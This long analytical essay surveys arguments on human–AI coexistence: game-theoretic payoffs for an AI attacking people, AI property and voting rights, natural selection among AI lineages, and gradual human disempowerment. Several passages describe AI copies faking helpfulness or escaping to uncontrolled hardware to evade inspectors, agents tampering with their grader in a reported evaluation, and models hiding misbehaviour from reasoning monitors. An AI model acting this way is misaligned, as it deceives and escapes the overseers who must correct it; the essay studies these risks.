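If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So the AI does better to attack either way, and the same is true for humans. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its own choice. Together the two sides get 2,000, although they could have had 6,000 by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

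Threatening to punish the AI for attacking would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off might help a little. Owners could still make the AI work for them nearly all the time, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. In one version, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer having it serve them to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000.

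This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, which leaves them with less than 2,999. They would rather ignore the AI and get 3,000, but then it would attack. People would also be tempted to cancel the right later, because whatever it gives the AI comes out of their own share.

Contracts are different because both sides gain. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 1 if there is no sale and 3 if there is an honest one. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller foresees this, so there is no sale. If the seller can sue, cheating gets the buyer only 2, so both sides do better by being honest.

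A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since the winner could destroy the court. Small contracts are easier to enforce. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and later design another. It would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it, so that its partners couldn't bargain by threatening to do so.

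Each side earns only 3 from each sale, but sales can go on indefinitely, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. For peace to hold, each side has to believe that the other will keep trading. Salib and Goldstein argue that a law granting AIs rights would help create this belief by showing that people understood what they could gain from peace.

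There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, neither side could copy itself or become many times more capable within a few years.

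Legal freedoms might also help if war isn't the default. If no AI system is strong enough to overthrow the world's governments, one with unusual goals could do best by campaigning for legal rights, getting a job and spending its pay on whatever it wants. People would gain from its work even if they didn't share its goals. Genetically engineered humans who were cleverer than everyone else would probably behave like this too, instead of starting a revolution. But people might not have time to adjust to artificial minds, as they would to engineered humans, who would be few at first and take twenty years to grow up.

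### How long the trading has to last

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. With enough discounting, no number of sales makes peace better than attacking, though they write that including it would in general just raise the number needed. If each sale is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Peace is better only if the value falls by less than 0.06 percent from one sale to the next, or about 20 percent a year with one sale a day.

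This limit has to cover both impatience and the risk that trade will end for some other reason. That risk may be large for a rapidly improving AI system, which may foresee a date after which people will have nothing it wants to buy. If both sides know which sale will be the last, each would rather attack than complete it. Expecting that, each would attack one sale earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no known end.

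They also keep the reward for attacking at 5,000 no matter how long the two sides have traded. In reality, an AI system that traded for years and then attacked could keep its earnings and seize other people's, so it would gain more by attacking as everyone grew richer.

In their defence, Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system could ignore the losses a war would bring only if it were strong enough to win quickly, with little damage to itself, and before people could destroy what it wanted. People could make this harder by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if they lost a war. That would harm the AI greatly, while people could still manage with ordinary computers.

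Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to have duties along with rights. A fine can deter an AI system only if the system has property to lose. Laws could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or buy political influence, with penalties far greater than the immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a general right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private.

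Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights, when they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. Rights matter only within a middle range of ability, as do the motives for seizing power that Bales considered. Within that range, Salib and Goldstein expect war unless AI systems have rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

Rights that only delay a war could leave people worse off. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI system that people could have defeated might use its earnings to become one that they can't. Their conclusion also depends on war being nearly certain without rights, which follows from the payoffs they chose. If an AI system would have stayed peaceful anyway, giving it wealth could make it more dangerous for little gain in safety.

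### Law that leaves the weak out

Strong parties can protect property rights among themselves and still rob everyone else. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native Americans could occupy their land but couldn't sell it to private buyers. Settlers relied on courts and title deeds to protect their own farms, often on land that had belonged to Native Americans. In 1832 the court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory. Neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson respected the ruling, and in 1838 the army drove the Cherokee out.

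Settlers who seized native land didn't worry that this would put their own farms at risk, because everyone could tell who counted as a settler. AI systems could draw an equally clear line between artificial and biological minds. That line would be harder to draw if emulations and heavily enhanced humans also owned property.

Being useful isn't always enough protection either. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover loans from imprisoned merchants. This was ruining Portugal's trade, but according to this account the king and nobles could do little to stop the Church.

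Another reader of Hanson's post replied that markets are fair only when people prevent the powerful from cheating, and that laws must therefore stop power from being centralized. If so, law can't replace a balance of power, because it needs one to work.

Legal protection would also have to last much longer than it ever has. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might become more frequent as digital minds speed up events. If a country has one such upheaval a century, and events move a thousand times faster, people would face one about every five weeks. Bank balances could change hands that often, even if factories couldn't. They conclude that people will need an extremely stable peace and equally stable protections.

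### How owners lose power without a theft

The law kept protecting the English aristocracy's estates during industrialization, but the aristocracy still fell behind economically because factories, railways and mines began to earn far more than land. Some landowners moved into industry, such as the Duke of Bridgewater, who opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines. But most of the growth came from new firms, many of which expanded out of their own profits and never needed landowners' money.

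Owners of today's companies could have the same trouble. An index fund holds shares in established firms, so it misses most of the growth if that growth happens in new ones. If newcomers gain 1 percent of all ownership in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls below half after 69 rounds. At 10 percent per round, this takes only seven rounds.

A ban on AI property would at least ensure that new property owners are human, but the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would let AI systems become owners too. This is a serious drawback of their plan, because the earnings that give an AI system a reason to remain peaceful also gradually transfer wealth to it. Governments could slow this transfer by giving everyone tradeable rights to resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space.

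The aristocracy also lost power legally, through Parliament, which extended the vote in stages from 1832, introduced a new tax on large inheritances in 1894 and ended the House of Lords' power to block budgets in 1911. Property rights protect owners only as long as lawmakers want them to, so it matters a great deal who can vote.

### One mind, one vote

If a democracy gave each artificial mind a vote, whoever made the most copies could end up controlling it. OpenAI's agents cost a little over $50 an hour in October. At that price, running 100 million copies for an hour on election day would cost about $5 billion, if there were enough hardware. If the price halved every two years, the cost would fall to about $300 million after eight years.

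Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would probably change their constitutions so that the richest candidate couldn't win by creating the most "voting-clones". For example, people might have to share one vote with all their copies. The same rule could apply to artificial minds without treating them as inferior. But someone could get around it by training a million slightly different minds instead of copying one, so governments would also have to limit how many new minds anyone could create.

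Welfare payments raise the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to support one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind would use 1/120 as much energy as a person. If every mind received an equal basic income and digital minds kept multiplying, the payment would eventually fall too low for a human to live on. Digital minds would also be a huge majority, and under ordinary democratic principles they could change both the payments and the property laws.

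Governments could deny AI systems the vote. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on this, but note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship often have secure property and no vote. Governments rarely tax these groups into ruin, because that would sacrifice the benefits of trading with them. The comparison is less reassuring if artificial minds eventually run the government, since humans would then be in the foreigners' position.

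Shulman and Bostrom think a generous bargain is possible. If digital minds had 99.99 percent of all resources and humans had 0.01 percent, humans could still be enormously rich, because digital minds would have made the economy so much larger. The hard part is ensuring that the digital minds never take the last 0.01 percent. One option they discuss is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the bargain and would pass that wish on to the successors they design.

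Building millions of minds to protect human property would mean mass-producing voters who reliably support a cause. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once this is possible, societies must either regulate the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote. A government that had built these voters would also know how to build millions more to keep itself in office.

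## Natural selection among artificial minds

A government that mass-produced loyal digital voters would be choosing which minds to multiply. The mix of artificial minds can also change without anyone choosing it, because some lineages will spread faster than others and their traits will become more common.

### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another, they must resemble the members they came from, and their differences must affect how many successors each has. These conditions don't require genes or even living things.

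*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. Models vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. A new model inherits its predecessor's weights, or at least its design and training data. Buyers pay for more copies of some models than of others. Inheritance doesn't require direct copying. After Internet Explorer lost users to Google's Chrome, Microsoft based a later browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's traits spread through a rival company.

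A small advantage can be enough for a lineage to become dominant, given enough training cycles. Suppose a lineage has 1 percent of all AI computing and grows 5 percent faster than the rest in each cycle. It will have half of the total after about 94 cycles, or less than 24 years if each cycle lasts three months. A human gene with the same advantage per generation would need well over 2,000 years to spread as far.

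### When two populations can share a world

Ecologists describe competition with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed them in the 1920s and 1930s. If *H* is the number of people and *A* the number of AI copies, the equations are

growth of *H* = *g* × *H* × (1 − (*H* + *aA*) ÷ *K*)

growth of *A* = *j* × *A* × (1 − (*A* + *bH*) ÷ *L*)

Here *K* is the number of people the Earth could support without AI, and *L* is the number of copies it could support without people. The constant *a* is the number of people whose room each copy takes up, and *b* is the number of copies whose room each person takes up. The constants *g* and *j* set how fast each population grows when it has plenty of room.

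The two populations can coexist stably only if *a* is less than *K*/*L* and *b* is less than *L*/*K*. This means each population must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's.

Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people or 100 billion copies. Coexistence then requires *a* below 0.1 and *b* below 10. If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 5, the populations settle at about 6.7 billion people and 67 billion copies. But if *a* rises to 0.12, 100 billion copies take up the room of 12 billion people. The Earth has room for only 10 billion, so people die out.

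If both sides needed exactly the same resources, *a* would be 0.1 and *b* would be 10. Any small extra advantage would then decide the contest, so lasting coexistence depends on each side using some resource that the other doesn't.

People and AI both need land and energy. A hectare of wheat stores food energy at an average rate of roughly 2 kilowatts, enough to feed about twenty people on bread alone. The same hectare under solar panels might yield 50 kilowatts, enough for about fifty AI chips. AI could also run in deserts or in space, where people can't easily live, while people have few resources that AI couldn't also use. AI could therefore survive alongside people more easily than people could survive alongside AI.

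In the equations, every effect of one population on the other is harmful. But at present people build AI's hardware and AI helps people produce more, so each can increase how many of the other the world can support. The outcome of the contest therefore depends on whether this mutual help lasts.

### Bostrom's case for controlling evolution

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worried more about what kind of mind would win after AI replaced people than about the replacement itself. In the first of two scenarios, uploaded minds hire specialized software for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for running their personal lives. Those that still do everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out, until a rich and complicated society has nobody conscious left. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious, but the ones that spread do only dull, repetitive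 work. Humour, love and play disappear because they don't help anyone multiply.

People today have far fewer descendants than they could. A man who wanted as many as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, but hardly anyone wants that. Human preferences evolved under different conditions, and human reproduction is slow, so the world economy has been able to grow faster than the population and make people richer. Uploads could copy themselves immediately, so those with the strongest wish to multiply would soon be the majority.

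Art and play might survive as a way to show off, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Bostrom doubts this because minds that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, just as bankers already prefer a bank statement to an expensive watch as evidence of wealth.

Preventing the wrong kinds of mind from arising wouldn't work either. Some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure, and stopping everyone else from becoming like them would mean freezing society. The remaining option is to change incentives, for example by taxing uploads that outsource their thinking and subsidizing minds that enjoy their lives. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no outside competitors.

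The strength of this argument depends on how much the policy slows growth. If a country grows 1 percent a year more slowly than a rival that starts out equally wealthy, it still has about 27 percent of their combined wealth after a century, which leaves a lot of time to negotiate. If it grows 10 percent a year more slowly, its share falls to 26 percent in ten years.

Bostrom also describes a way for the less efficient minds to survive without a singleton at the start. In a war over resources, they could join a coalition while it still needed members. If minds could let others inspect their motives and could permanently bind themselves to agreements, the coalition's other members couldn't turn on them after winning. The coalition would in effect become a singleton, but only after a damaging war. Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario, and warns that a singleton might turn into a permanent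 tyranny.

### Breeding or blind selection

Hendrycks thinks that evolution among AIs would go badly by default. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own traits at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A company that tells its AI never to break the law will sometimes lose to one that only tells its AI not to get caught. An AI system that is easy to switch off will get switched off more often than one that a business can't run without. A system that merely seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Companies and customers can make all these choices without wanting selfish AI.

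Animals evolve to help one another mainly when they are helping relatives or can expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would lead AI systems to help people once the systems were better than people at everything.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, because they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones breed. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and companies decide which models to train, copy and retire. Laboratories also borrow ideas from one another and redesign their systems in large jumps, so small inherited differences have less chance to build up.

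The two philosophers accept that breeding doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also accept that systems that "went feral", copying themselves without supervision, could be a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does, but they worry more that a breeder scenario will turn into an ecosystem. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which people rely on to stay in control. Anyone can also copy and modify an open-weight model. And imperfect controls favour whatever gets past them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

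Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different aims, and this was still breeding. People still set the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites coding agents and keeps the promising versions. Chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. Even if some AI did go feral, Boudry expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a winner.

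The comparison with chess is weak, because a chess program can't do anything except choose moves. Breeding also works only if the breeder can recognize the trait that matters, which is easy with a dog that bites. In the OpenAI evaluation of July 2026 that ended in a break-in at another company, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Those agents weren't evolving, but a developer who had kept the highest scorers would have selected for cheating. Boudry points out that laboratories retrain models when they find deception. This selects against deception that the laboratories can find, and may favour deception that escapes detection.

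The dispute has continued in the journal *PNAS*. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave threat doesn't justify delaying cost-effective measures. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller's team wants people to have "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. That would be hard to achieve now that people have downloaded many capable models.

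### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents the most detailed model of selection among AI lineages. It tests when Butler's conjecture holds that machines will treat people well as long as the machines depend on them. Dependence alone isn't enough, because if one lineage helps people and people then build more data centres, selfish rivals that did nothing to help can use those data centres too.

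The model divides time into training cycles of three months to a year. The copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, and each uses the same amount of computing. In every cycle, a copy either puts all its resources into making more copies or diverts a fraction *c* of those resources to doing something useful for people. Each lineage has an inherited tendency to help, *f*, which is the share of its copies that do so.

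Most cycles are normal, and then helping only slows a lineage down. But with probability *p*, something goes wrong for all its copies at once, such as a flaw in their shared weights or a power failure. People then restore some copies, a helpful one with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people direct their help. Each restored copy gains *hH* successors on average, and every copy gains another *hA* from the lineage's own ability to recover.

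Growth compounds from one cycle to the next, so a single disaster can undo any number of good cycles. A lineage that grows by 50 percent in each of 49 cycles and loses everything in the fiftieth ends with nothing. If some of its copies had helped people, it would have grown more slowly, but it would have had a form of insurance, because people would have restored part of it.

The lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth, which is

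*p* × log(*hA* + (1 − *s*)*hH* + *f r hH*) + (1 − *p*) × log(*m*(1 − *f c*))

where *m* is the number of successors a selfish copy has in a normal cycle, and *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the difference between a helpful copy's chance of restoration and a selfish one's. The first part covers shared failures and the second part normal cycles. As *f* rises, the first part goes up and the second goes down. The two effects balance when

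*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*

If the result is below 0, selection favours no help, and if it is above 1, every copy helps. The formula applies when people direct help toward the right copies more often than not (*s* above one half). Selection favours helping more strongly when failures are common and helping takes little from the helper (*p*/*c*). It favours helping less when selfish copies are restored by mistake (the middle term) or when the lineage can recover by itself (the last term).

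Suppose failures happen in 2 percent of cycles, helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, and people direct their help correctly 90 percent of the time. Then *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.1, *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8. If AI can't recover by itself, *f* = 0.2 − 0.1225 = 0.0775, so about 7.8 percent of copies help. The share falls to zero once AI's own capacity to recover reaches about 6.3 percent of what people provide.

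| How often people choose correctly | AI can't recover by itself | AI's own capacity is 5% of people's | AI's own capacity is 10% of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% help | 15% help | 10% help |
| 95% | 15% help | 9% help | 4% help |
| 90% | 8% help | 2% help | None help |
| 85% | None help | None help | None help |

People can do much better by also rewarding helpful copies in normal times. Suppose a copy that people reward gets extra resources worth a fraction *B* of its normal yield. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours help from every copy once *rB* is at least *c*. With the numbers above, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough, however rare failures are. Customers who pay for useful AI already provide something like this reward, but what looks useful to them may not help people in general.

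The formula also assumes that copies act independently, but copies with the same weights often respond alike. Lo and Zhao find that if all copies of a lineage do the same thing in each cycle, selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the example, it favours none.

### How the incentive to help disappears

A lineage of artificial minds can spend resources on its own recovery instead of on helping people. Once recovery protects the lineage more than helping people would with the same resources, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring recovery. People might see no gradual decline in help to warn them.

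The incentive can also disappear without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of copies, each copy gets less human help as the AI population grows. Suppose AI's own capacity starts at 1 percent of what people provide per copy. Once the AI population has grown a little over sixfold, that ratio passes 6.3 percent and no copies help. The change is permanent if AI can keep growing without people.

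Somebody also has to make the effort to work out which copies deserve help, and careless people benefit from that effort too. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two inherited types. When the benefits reach everyone equally, the careful type grows more slowly because only it makes the effort, and it eventually disappears. In the example, if careful people never make mistakes and careless people choose at random, careful people must be at least 71 percent of the population before selection favours any helpfulness in AI.

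Human evolution is too slow for this to matter soon, and people can change their habits without changing their genes. But companies face the same problem now. A firm that pays for a thorough audit of an AI supplier also protects competitors who paid nothing. A tax-funded inspectorate would avoid this problem, provided its inspectors could tell real help from a good imitation.

Direct control can replace voluntary rewards for a while. In another version of the model, inspectors reduce the number of successors of any copy they judge to be selfish. A copy can respond by helping, by faking helpfulness, or by escaping to hardware that inspectors don't control. Suppose inspectors are wrong 10 percent of the time, and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, faking by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent. Helpful copies then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent.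 A smaller penalty doesn't deter selfish copies, and a larger one harms misjudged helpful copies so much that fakers, who never get caught in this model, do better.

Something like this has happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

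When controls end, selection starts to favour whatever traits spread best under the new conditions. Suppose people then help all copies equally, and being fully helpful reduces a copy's reproduction by 5 percent per cycle. After 50 cycles, or about one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful copies to selfish ones has fallen to about 8 percent of its starting value.

If people keep favouring helpful copies, the decline can be much slower. In simulations with 50 cycles to a human generation, on average at least 87 percent of behaviour was still helpful during the first generation after controls ended. It then fell towards 20 to 48 percent, taking between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to get close to those levels. Good behaviour soon after deregulation would therefore be poor evidence that it would last. The slow pace also supports Boudry and Friederich, because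 developers are unlikely to leave a lineage unchanged for so long.

### Whether the help would be enough

Selection can favour some helpfulness and still leave people worse off every year. In the second half of their model, Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies make the human population grow, selfish ones make it shrink, and both effects become stronger as AI outnumbers people. If AI's influence has no limit, and a helpful copy does as much good as a selfish one does harm, at least half of all copies must help to keep the human population from shrinking. The 7.8 percent in the example would be enough only if a helpful copy did about twelve times as much good as a selfish one did harm.

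When helpfulness stays below the required level and AI can outgrow people without their support, the human population falls to zero. This doesn't happen if the AI population can't recover by itself. As people become fewer, they restore fewer AI copies, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply. AI's harmful influence then fades and people can recover. Butler's reasoning therefore holds only in part, because AI's dependence on people prevents human extinction but doesn't ensure that people live comfortably.

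Between these cases, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran their simulation 1,000 times from the same starting conditions, varying only the timing of failures. In 52 percent of the runs, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Early failures helped people by holding AI back while the human population was still growing and becoming more useful to AI.

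*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a different model. It represents physical, psychological and social relations between people and AI, in which each side supplies what the other needs and governance limits conflict. Under certain conditions, the system has exactly one equilibrium, which it approaches from any starting point. In simulations, mutual benefit with moderate governance produced almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, only slight benefits for both sides, or stunted development.

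The two models don't really contradict each other. Chakraborty asks whether a balance is stable while mutual benefit and governance are in place. Lo and Zhao ask whether the behaviour that produces those conditions would survive competition from lineages that avoid the effort of helping and people who avoid the effort of checking. Even a balance that recovers from every shock can fail if the rules that maintain it weaken.

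Inheritance could also tie humans and AIs together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines parents passing copies of their AI's algorithms to their children's devices. An AI that helped a family thrive would then spread with that family, and the two might evolve as a unit, somewhat as cells did with the bacteria that became their mitochondria. But companies currently distribute the same model to millions of unrelated customers, so its success doesn't depend on any one family's.

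### What the numbers leave out

Nobody has measured the quantities in these models. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible values, assuming that AI couldn't recover by itself and that people gave no rewards in normal times. In just 2.4 percent of the combinations, selection favoured enough help for humans to survive. This rose to 36.4 percent with rewards worth 20 percent of a copy's yield. Without rewards, but with more favourable ranges for four of the quantities, it was 99.7 percent. These percentages depend on which values one considers plausible, so they are not the odds of human survival.

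The probability of a shared failure is especially uncertain, because there is no record of an event that destroyed every copy of a model and after which people didn't restore it. Ordinary crashes don't count, because companies keep backups of the weights and software restarts failed programs automatically. If AI systems ever controlled those backups, they might soon pass the limit beyond which helping people no longer benefits them. In 95 percent of the combinations, selection favoured no help once AI's own capacity to recover was a tenth of what people provided.

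Even perfect measurements would only show how large a population is, not how much power it has. There are an estimated 2.5 million ants for every person, but humans are more powerful. A population can also be large because others find it useful. As Boudry and Friederich note, humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, but humans decide how many cattle there are.

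A human population can also shrink for reasons other than competition. Japan's has been falling for more than a decade, mainly because people there have few children. Conversely, the human population could keep growing for centuries while AI systems made every important decision. Lo and Zhao would count this as coexistence if both populations kept growing, even if AI grew much faster and people's share of the total approached zero.

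## Institutions that no longer need people

Even without a war or a coup, AI systems could come to make every important decision. Governments, companies and the media depend on people, which is partly why they look after them, and AI may end this dependence one task at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system is hostile. Its co-author David Duvenaud drew the comparison with the English aristocracy.

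### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions through explicit and implicit controls. Explicit controls are deliberate choices, such as voting, suing or buying one product instead of another. Implicit controls come from dependence. An institution that needs people's work, attention or consent has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate, whether or not they have a vote. In August 1980 Poles had no free elections, but strikes that began at the Gdańsk shipyard spread across the country and forced the government to allow an independent trade union. The government was able to suppress the union sixteen months later because enough soldiers and police obeyed.

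Governments that depend on people's work have a financial reason to educate them, which AI could remove. Suppose educating a child costs a government $120,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000, of which the government collects 30 percent. The government gets back $150,000, so even a ruler who didn't care about children would build schools. If AI does most jobs and schooling adds only $100,000 to earnings, the government gets back $30,000 and loses $90,000 on each child, so schools survive only because voters want them.

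Voters may get what they want for a long time, but explicit controls such as elections depend on implicit ones, such as the government's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. Those risks mostly disappear once machines do the work and guard the streets, and their owners pay the taxes. An election then binds only rulers who choose to respect it. Voters with less power are also less able to stop institutions from replacing more people, which weakens the implicit controls further.

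### The economy, culture and the state

People direct the economy by earning money and choosing how to spend it. If wages fall far enough, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to serve one another, governments and the owners of machines. The owners can still give orders, but a manager who often overrules a better-informed AI system will lose business to one who doesn't, so the owners may end up with companies whose decisions they can't understand.

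Culture has always needed human minds to carry it. The Shakers, an American Christian sect whose members gave up sex and children, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and only a handful today. An idea can do great harm and still spread, but one that ruins its followers tends to run out of them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarize songs, news and arguments. If they also became the main audience, an idea could spread regardless of its effect on people. Most media still make their money from human attention, so that is some way off. A more immediate worry is that AI companions, which are never tired or busy, compete with human friends.

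A state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An AI civil service might be faster and more honest than today's, and citizens might be glad of it. It might also draft laws so long and complex that no legislator could understand them without AI help. People would still vote, but AI systems would have framed their choices.

When the economy, culture or the state fails people, they usually repair it through one of the others. British mills worked small children for twelve hours a day, reformers publicized it, and Parliament restricted the practice in 1833. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all three systems could gradually stop serving people at the same time, each making the others worse.

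| Where people lose influence | Effect on the economy | Effect on culture | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | | Media chase the money of companies and machine owners | AI companies pay most of the taxes and gain a hold over lawmakers |
| Culture | Customers and workers stop objecting to automation | | Voters can't agree on what is wrong, or come to prefer rule by AI |
| State | Laws favour automated firms over workers and consumers | Governments use AI to shape opinion | |

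This can happen without anyone wanting it. A company automates its invoices, a ministry automates its benefit claims and a busy voter asks a chatbot which party to support, and each saves time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the sum of many such local delegations, which are often rational. If a company delegates too much, its board can reverse the decision, but humanity has no equivalent body.

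When institutions delegate a task to AI, people can also lose the skills they would need to take it back. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that because human deliberation looks slow and expensive, institutions hand over more of it, people get out of practice, and eventually they can no longer contest what AI systems decide. There is some evidence that people do lose skill. At four Polish centres, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they had begun using it regularly. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study wasn't randomized, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.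 Doctors can presumably also relearn the skill, and there is no comparable evidence for Sahoo's claim that the loss becomes irreversible.

### What oil did to governments

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect schools and courts, because its income doesn't depend on productive citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people. In 2022, countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, got an average of 11.5 percent of their revenue from corporate taxes and roughly half from personal income taxes and social security contributions. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies began to supply shares like these, Drago and Laine would see the curse taking hold. They think it would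 be worse than the oil curse, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices.

Researchers dispute whether oil does this to governments. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil states were 50 percent more likely than other states to be autocracies and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. But the cause may be weak institutions, which could also keep a country from developing much besides oil. To avoid this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades. They reported in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that these countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the curse appeared only after the 1970s, when governments of developing countries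 took over oil profits that foreign companies had been keeping.

Economists also disagree about how natural resources affect economic growth. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (2016), by Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, reviewed 43 studies. About 40 percent of the research found that resources slowed growth, 40 percent found no effect and 20 percent found that they helped.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the resource curse depends on who collects the money. That would be a problem for most proposals to support people who can't live on wages, because they have governments tax AI heavily and share out the proceeds. A government that did this would get its income much as an oil state does, and might have the same incentives.

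Oil income alone doesn't determine how a government behaves, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists quoted by Drago and Laine, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power during a rebellion and had good reason to buy support. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones would need to buy support.

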